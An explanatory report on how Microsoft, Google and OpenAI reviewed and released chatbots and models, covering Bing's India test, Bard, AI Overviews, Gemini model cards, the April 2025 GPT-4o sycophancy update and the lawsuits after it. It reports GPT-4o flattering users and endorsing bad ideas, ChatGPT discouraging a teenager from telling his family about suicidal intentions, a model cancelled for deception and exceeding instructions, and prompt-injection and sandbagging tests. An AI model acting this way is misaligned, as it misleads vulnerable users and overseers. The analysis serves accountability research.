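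A laboratory test would probably have worked too. If Microsoft had asked 50 people to hold one two-hour conversation each working day for two weeks, and to be as provocative as Roose, it would have had 500 long conversations. By the rule of three, these would have had at least a 95 percent chance of exposing any fault that occurs in more than about 1 in 170 such conversations. Nobody has published the actual rate. But the fault was probably fairly common in long, provocative conversations, because disturbing replies surfaced within days of the launch, when few users can have spent two hours provoking Bing.

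The NYU center argued for the opposite policy, that Microsoft and its rivals should keep new products in the laboratory until they were "fully tested and made safe". No company could meet that standard for a chatbot. More practically, Microsoft could have used its waitlist to read the longest conversations of the first few thousand people before it let in the next group. Microsoft wrote that it had released Bing in increments for this purpose, but the increments added up to a million users in two weeks, which left little time to study the results.

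### How much the India test mattered

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified at the trial that the India test posed little danger but set a bad precedent. She left in late 2024, when OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence.

She was probably right about the danger. Outside experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its public release found it poor at building working exploits for software flaws. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own. The most worrying result was that GPT-4 could save several hours for someone researching nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, though access to it was not enough to build one. The unpleasant replies that users in India reported are a much smaller problem.

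Mowshowitz argues that the test had a more lasting effect, which was to put the idea of Sydney into the training data of later models. But most writing about Sydney came after the public preview launched in February, so that launch is the more likely cause.

It is harder to tell whether the India test set a precedent. People who skip a review without consequences may be more willing to skip another, and within about a year OpenAI's leaders disagreed over whether a model could bypass the same safety board. But Microsoft ran the India test, the later dispute was within OpenAI, and no testimony or reporting connects the two.

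Without the review, the companies may also have missed useful information. To get approval for India, Microsoft would have had to document the known risks, and the safety board could have asked for the results before considering a wider release. Its members might then have read the complaints about Sydney in November or December, while Microsoft still had time to limit conversation length before the launch.

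## Google: Bard, AI Overviews and experimental Gemini models

Google had a working chatbot 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its leaders would not offer it to the public. Less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google released Bard against the advice of two of its reviewers and called it an experiment. It used similar labels for AI-written search answers and for a 2025 Gemini model that it released without a safety report.

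### LaMDA and the AI Test Kitchen

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) at its annual developer conference in May 2021. The company showed conversations in which the model spoke as the planet Pluto and as a paper airplane, but did not let outsiders try it. Two engineers behind the project, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted to release an earlier version. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in 2022.

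Google's measurements gave the executives good reason to wait. In a January 2022 paper, its researchers reported that human raters judged 95.2 percent of LaMDA's responses safe. Testers had tried to provoke the model in some conversations, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer unsafe replies. But known sources supported only 73.2 percent of the responses that made claims about the outside world, which is a serious fault for a company whose main product answers questions.

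In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, told The Washington Post that he believed the model was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him the next month. Lemoine became convinced even though he knew how such systems worked, so reviewers could expect some members of the public to form similar beliefs.

Google had more to lose than a start-up from an embarrassing chatbot. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told employees in December 2022 that the company was moving more conservatively because of the risk to its reputation, CNBC reported.

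In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered three demos. In one, users named a place and LaMDA described it. In another, they named a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation about dogs, in which the model tried to return to dogs if the user changed the subject. Users could mark replies as offensive, off topic or untrue.

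The app limited both how many people could use LaMDA and what they could do with it, whereas OpenAI's waitlist for DALL·E 2 had limited only the number of users. Someone using the dog demo could not easily ask for medical advice. This kept Google's risk low, but Google also learned little about how people would use an open chatbot, a question it faced a few months later.

### Bard's launch as an experiment

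Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Outside testers tried Bard for the next six weeks. About 80,000 employees also helped test it, four times as many as had tested Google Buzz. This time the staff found serious problems. Bloomberg reported that one employee called Bard a "pathological liar". Another said its instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death.

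Google opened Bard to people on a waitlist in the United States and Britain on March 21. The New York Times reported in April that two members of the company's Responsible Innovation group had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed their recommendation from the risk review and played down the dangers, according to two people familiar with the process. Bloomberg also reported that she had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready.

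Gennai disputed much of this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. If that was the rule, calling Bard an experiment weakened the review, because leaders received evidence of its faults but not the reviewers' judgment on whether to launch it. The reviewers also had no power to stop the launch. Leaders may reasonably overrule reviewers, but they should know when they are doing so.

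The waitlist made Google's defense somewhat stronger, since a small launch exposes fewer people to bad advice. But on May 10, fifty days after the launch, Google dropped the waitlist and opened Bard in 180 countries and territories. Google still called Bard an experiment, but it was no longer the limited experiment its leaders had used to justify the release.

The European Union was not among those places. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's handling of personal data in the EU, said Google had given it neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection assessment for Bard. Google postponed the EU launch until July 13 and agreed to report to the commission three months later. The commission was thus able to delay a launch, which the two reviewers could not do, though its concern was privacy rather than dangerous advice.

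Competition affected the timing of Bard's release. Bard had the same basic weakness that had kept LaMDA inside the company. Google had improved the model, but the larger change was that its rivals now had popular chatbots. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, called the push for dominance among AI companies a "race to the bottom". Google renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024.

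### AI-written answers in Google Search

Google ran a much longer trial of AI-written search answers. In May 2023 it let Americans join through Search Labs, its site for unfinished search features. The system finds web pages relevant to a question, has a language model summarize them, and shows the summary above the usual links. By Google's count, people used these summaries billions of times during the trial.

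In March 2024 Google began showing AI summaries to a small share of American users who had not signed up for them. On May 14 it made the summaries a default part of search for everyone in the United States, under the name AI Overviews. Users could select a filter that showed only web links, but they could not switch the summaries off.

Within days, people were sharing absurd results. One summary suggested mixing nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea from an 11-year-old joke on the forum Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The model had repeated jokes from its sources as serious advice rather than inventing the answers.

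Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on May 30 that some of the screenshots were fake and that almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before that answer spread. Google had made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum advice, and stricter conditions for showing summaries on health questions.

Reid also said that Google had found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview. An answer can be false without breaking a content policy, so this figure does not measure how often the answers were wrong. It also counts each query only once, no matter how many people entered it.

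She argued that Google had tested the feature extensively but that nothing quite compared with millions of people trying new searches. That is a fair explanation for the answer about rocks, because few people ask that question in earnest. It works less well for the pizza answer, because a cook might easily ask how to keep cheese in place. Even without guessing that exact question, testers could have asked about subjects on which the web is full of jokes and checked whether the summaries took the jokes seriously.

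There had also been warnings during the trial. In August 2023 Gizmodo reported that the test version listed supposed benefits of slavery and gave cooking instructions for a poisonous mushroom. Google had evidence from a year of use by volunteers, far more than OpenAI had before it released ChatGPT. But Google did not say in advance what error rate would delay showing the feature by default, so it is hard to know what result could have stopped that change.

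AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025, according to Google. The summaries appear automatically, so this figure includes people who did not choose to see them. The problems with health answers continued. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that some summaries gave misleading medical information, including normal ranges for liver tests without important context. Google said many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, but it removed summaries for some of the liver questions.

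### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on March 25, 2025, without publishing a model card, the document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google then changed the model's label and audience faster than it documented the model.

| Date in 2025 | Access to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Developers and paying users of the Gemini app, as "experimental" | None |
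| By March 30 | Free users of the app too, with lower limits | None |
| April 4 | Developers could pay for higher limits, as a "preview" | None |
| Mid-April | As before | A six-page model card |
| May 9 | As before | An updated model card |
| June 17 | General availability | A technical report |

Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw the missing report as a violation of two public commitments. Google made the first in July 2023, when it and six other companies voluntarily promised President Joe Biden's administration to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public that was more powerful than the best of that time. The reports were to cover the models' abilities, limitations and safety tests.

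Google made the second commitment at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies there promised to be open about how they carried out their safety measures, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed that they should still give trusted parties, such as their home governments, the details they withheld from the public, as appropriate.

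Tulsee Doshi, who leads Google's Gemini products, told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said such releases were meant to put out a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before a production launch. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available.

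Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the free users of an app with about 350 million monthly users, and developers could soon pay to use it. Google also advertised the model as one that "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", which is hard to reconcile with the argument that it was too preliminary to count as a significant release. That argument would make sense for a model that had a few hundred testers and changed every week, because a report on it could be out of date before anyone read it.

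Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the date of its last update and says that Google may revise the card as the model improves. Google could have published the test results it had on March 25 in the same kind of dated, revisable card.

The wording of the 2023 promise gives Google only a partial defense. The promise covers public releases and makes no exception for experiments, but it sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it kept the promise by publishing the documents later. The Seoul commitment is even looser. The delay still defeated much of the documents' purpose, because a report that arrives three weeks later gives little help to people who want to know a model's risks before they use it. If an "experimental" label could postpone the duty to publish until general availability, a company could postpone it for as long as it kept the label, and Google kept the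 beta label on Gmail for five years.

Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the first card "meager". Google said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out versions Google had adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

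According to the fuller technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which users might have wanted to know earlier. The threshold is an early warning, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

In August 2025, 60 British members of Parliament and the House of Lords signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitment and said the release set a dangerous precedent. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to state which governments and outside groups test each model and when. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

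The legislators' definition of deployment is better because it depends on what people can do, not on what the company calls the release. Google has since moved toward it in practice. It released Gemini 3 Pro to developers as a preview in November 2025 and published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. It also published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in the month it released that model.

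### Google's launch procedure in 2026

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate reviews for models and for the products built on them. Launch Review, a forum at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves model releases. Products go through a central review by risk experts and through forums that specialize in particular kinds of application. Google also expands models and products across languages and regions in phases, to allow time for safety work in each.

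The AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. Google does not describe it as having a vote on individual launches.

The most detailed rules for models are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind lists four versions, from May 2024 to April 2026. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. They concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The latest version adds lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks, to catch harm that is significant but not severe. The review of a new model works as follows:

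1. Before the first release outside the company, Google tests how close the model is to each level.
2. If the model has reached none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable.
3. If it has reached one, Google adds safeguards and assesses the risk that remains. At a Critical Capability Level, it must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough.
4. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after it agrees.
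5. After release, Google monitors the model and sends any material change in the safety case back for review.

The first release to outsiders triggers this assessment, whatever the company calls the release, so an "experimental" label would not have exempted Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

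The evidence includes automated tests, red teaming and the views of experts inside and outside the company. For Gemini 3, the outside testers included Apollo Research, and Britain's AI Security Institute had early access. Reviewers may also consider the size of the release. This partly corrects the weakness in the review of ChatGPT, but only for models that have reached a level.

Reviewers can also consider other companies' models when they judge the risk of misuse. If a rival already offers similar abilities with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning is weaker for casual misuse than for expert attackers, as Grok's edit button showed. It also allows the least careful company to lower the standard for the rest.

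It is less clear who decides. The framework does not name the governance function or its members. The function may be the Launch Review forum or may report to it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, says that the latest version improved the framework overall but that its section on governance is thin. It also criticizes the framework for relying on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

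On paper, Google cannot release a model outside the company without approval. Its rules for products are less clear. Google writes that the Launch Review forum "approves" models, but only that experts review applications. The failures of Bard and AI Overviews were mostly product failures, such as bad advice and jokes presented as facts, and the Frontier Safety Framework would not have caught them. It is unclear from Google's published rules whether an objection from experts would delay a similar product today.

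### How Google released Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its first new flagship model in almost a year, in stages. On September 30, 2026, it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program, which helps organizations find and repair flaws in their computer systems. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such abilities "requires a phased approach", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026). Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing process.

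The Fairwind Program had more than 650 member organizations by then, and they received a version of Argon without its usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Giving defenders a head start is sensible because they can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. But calling this a low-risk release to a small number of testers would stretch the framework's exception, so Google should have completed its capability assessment before September 30.

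Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that Google would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers. Google did so thirteen days later, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists developers, businesses and subscribers to two paid plans among those who could then use the model. It also reports that, in one of Google's tests, outside experts trying to get help with biological weapons unlocked less than 1 percent of the subtasks they tested. In another, attackers hid instructions in material the model was reading, and 0.7 percent of the attacks succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who can try 1,000 times would expect about seven successes.

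Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It assesses the model against the framework's levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and covers independent testing. One section considers whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, though it reported that some parts of the work were becoming automated.

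The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed almost the same schedule. Google announced it on October 28 and planned to give it to Fairwind members that week (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*). On November 10, again 13 days after the announcement, Google opened it to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which costs at least $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

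Two releases are too few to prove that Google follows a fixed timetable, but identical intervals are more likely if the dates depended mainly on a plan than if each model had to wait for a particular result. Google could remove the doubt by publishing, before the first stage, the results it would require before starting the second.

In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next major release would come in June, but Gemini 3.5 Pro, the model most observers expected, never appeared. According to Mills, Axios attributed the delay partly to poor morale at Google DeepMind. She mentions no safety review that stopped the model, so the episode is not evidence that such a review can block a release.

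## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update passed the company's formal tests, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt wrong. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the chatbot was flattering people and endorsing bad ideas.

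### GPT-4o's first release

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024. The launch was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The Washington Post reported that July that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

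OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. His team had done practice runs and scheduled human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives, including Mira Murati, that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

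The fallback makes the party invitations look less reckless, because OpenAI could expect to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the last tests found. A bad result would probably change the version rather than the launch date. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, knew in advance that it would have little time. Reviewers in a hurry can still catch an obvious failure, but they don't have much time to investigate a result that is only unusual.

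The single week was only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries had tried successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which reports the results, is dated August 8, 12 weeks after the launch, whereas Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after that model's release.

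The framework covered catastrophic risks, so even a month of its tests would probably not have revealed the problem that appeared a year later.

### How the model learned to flatter

OpenAI published two accounts of the April update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29) attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training and the review in detail. Willison (2025), who had found the first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

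Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated GPT-4o went beyond flattery, the mildest form, and also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". The chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

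OpenAI trains each update, as it did the first ChatGPT, to favor answers that earn high scores. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

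An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

- honest answer: 0.8 − 0.4*w*
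- flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.375. A change that raises *w* from 0.10 to 0.25 does no visible harm, and neither does a second change of the same size if engineers test it separately. Together, the two changes raise *w* to 0.40, and training starts to favor flattery.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

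### What each check found

OpenAI reviewed every new version of the model before launch, including this one. Its engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them down to a handful, and eventually released one known inside the company as HH.

The first check was a set of automated tests of chat performance, personality, and skills such as math and coding. The results generally looked good, but no test in the launch review measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company must have thought it mattered. Testing for it was also feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

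Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's statement could still be literally true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the company would then have had a clearer warning than its account suggests.

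The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user, and they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI tested for deception and false statements as well, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming and catastrophic-risk testing for its most advanced models and for risky new products. HH scored well on safety. A flattering chatbot does a different kind of harm, because the user has no bad intent and each answer may look harmless when a tester reads it in isolation.

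The last check on OpenAI's list was an A/B test. The company gave the new version, HH, to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. According to four employees, the users who got HH liked its answers better and were more likely to come back every day.

The A/B test had the same flaw as the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery was therefore bound to do well. Testing it on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion, much as testing Google Buzz on another 20,000 employees would have misled Google.

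### Why the numbers won

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but no published account says who made the final decision. The testers could advise against a launch but not stop it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the testers' "vibe check" after the A/B test, which would mean that the testers were objecting to an update that already had good results.

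OpenAI had some reason to overrule the testers. A feeling that something is off is hard to compare between versions, and a company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed HH for a few days to test their concern, for instance by showing the old and new versions the same 200 bad plans and counting how many each one endorsed. An increase from 20 to 50 would have given the testers quantitative evidence of their own.

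### The withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected users to notice little, although Sam Altman posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

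OpenAI fixed the problem quickly, but it had rolled out the update even faster. If it had paused for a week at 1 percent of users, about five million people would have received the update instead of up to 500 million. But users in the A/B test had not alerted OpenAI to the problem, so a pause would have helped only if someone had read what users wrote and not just counted their votes.

Restoring the previous version did not end the problem, because the April update had worsened an existing fault and made it much easier to see. The previous version, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been receiving odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person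 ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into the messages.

### Promises and later evidence

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability or its personality, as grounds to block a launch, even if it can't measure them exactly and the A/B test looks good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch review and improve its other tests
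- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- let users choose among several default personalities

OpenAI kept some of these promises within months. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included results for sycophancy. By November, customers could choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the standard safety tests for future models will also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

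The promise to block launches is harder to check. The October announcement does not give a score that a model must reach before release, and neither it nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation mentions a launch that OpenAI stopped under the new rule. The announcement contains some evidence that the review still had gaps. OpenAI built a new test from more than 1,000 conversations about mental health. The mid-August version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in only 27 percent of them, compared with 92 percent for the October version. OpenAI chose difficult conversations on purpose, so 27 percent does not describe ordinary use. But it released the August version three and a half months after promising a better review, and apparently learned of this weakness only later.

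Outside tests of GPT-5 were more favorable. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that the model detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. A related measure, daily return visits, was one of those on which HH had done well.

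### How many users showed signs of distress

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that another 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

These percentages look tiny until one multiplies them. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets the first beside the 800 million weekly users that Altman had recently reported:

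- possible psychosis or mania: 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week
- possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week

The two groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. Both estimates are also uncertain, because a detector for something so rare produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of the people without signs of psychosis or mania, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. The detector would also miss some people who are in trouble. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

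None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any week even if chatbots did not exist, and some of them would talk about it to whatever was available. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15 percent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's users. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, among those who used ChatGPT most, but that may be because lonely or troubled people use it more.

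There is better evidence that the choice of model affects how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Clinicians who compared responses in difficult conversations found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and a better answer does not always lead to a better outcome. Still, a company that can reduce undesirable answers by that much has some influence over what happens to these users.

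OpenAI could study cause and effect more directly, because its A/B tests already compare different versions of the model. Suppose a more sycophantic version increased the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week by half, from 0.07 to 0.105 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 95 percent confidence level, OpenAI would need about 112,000 users in each group, and more if its detector made many errors. With only 10,000 in each group, about seven users would show such signs with the old version and ten or eleven with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. In April 2025 OpenAI could not have made this comparison with any number of users, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Users who became dependent on the chatbot would have raised its daily return rate and made HH look better.

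### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. Some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Collingridge wrote about industries that come to depend on a technology, but users' dependence on GPT-4o was partly emotional. The flattery that made the model risky may also have made it harder to withdraw.

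In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, filed the first of the lawsuits over suicides linked to GPT-4o. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. He died on April 11, two weeks before the April update came out, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

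Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which cites the Associated Press. The week of testing in 2024 may come up again if these cases go to trial. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

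On February 3, 2026, a California judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported the coordination, and the Raines opposed it. In the San Francisco Superior Court file for *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to create psychological dependence through "heightened sycophancy", a memory for intimate details and a humanlike manner.

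By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations representing the plaintiffs, had described the original cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o. The group now appears to cover later models too. One new plaintiff is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

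A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this standard does not apply. The families reply that sycophancy and similar features are design choices, and that a dangerous design is a defect. Even if they win that argument, they will have to show that the design contributed to each death or injury, and they cannot show this from OpenAI's estimates.

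Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged, and say it hurried from one model to the next with too little testing. As in the FTC's case over Buzz, much will depend on what the company promised. The states can probably argue that those promises were misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

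## OpenAI's release procedure and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before its planned release, because in tests it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's main written rules for releases, the Preparedness Framework, date from 2023 and mostly concern how much damage a model could do or help someone do. The company was already rewriting them when it canceled the model.

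### The Preparedness Framework since 2023

OpenAI published the first version, as a beta, in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It has three main categories, each with two thresholds.

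| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
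| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

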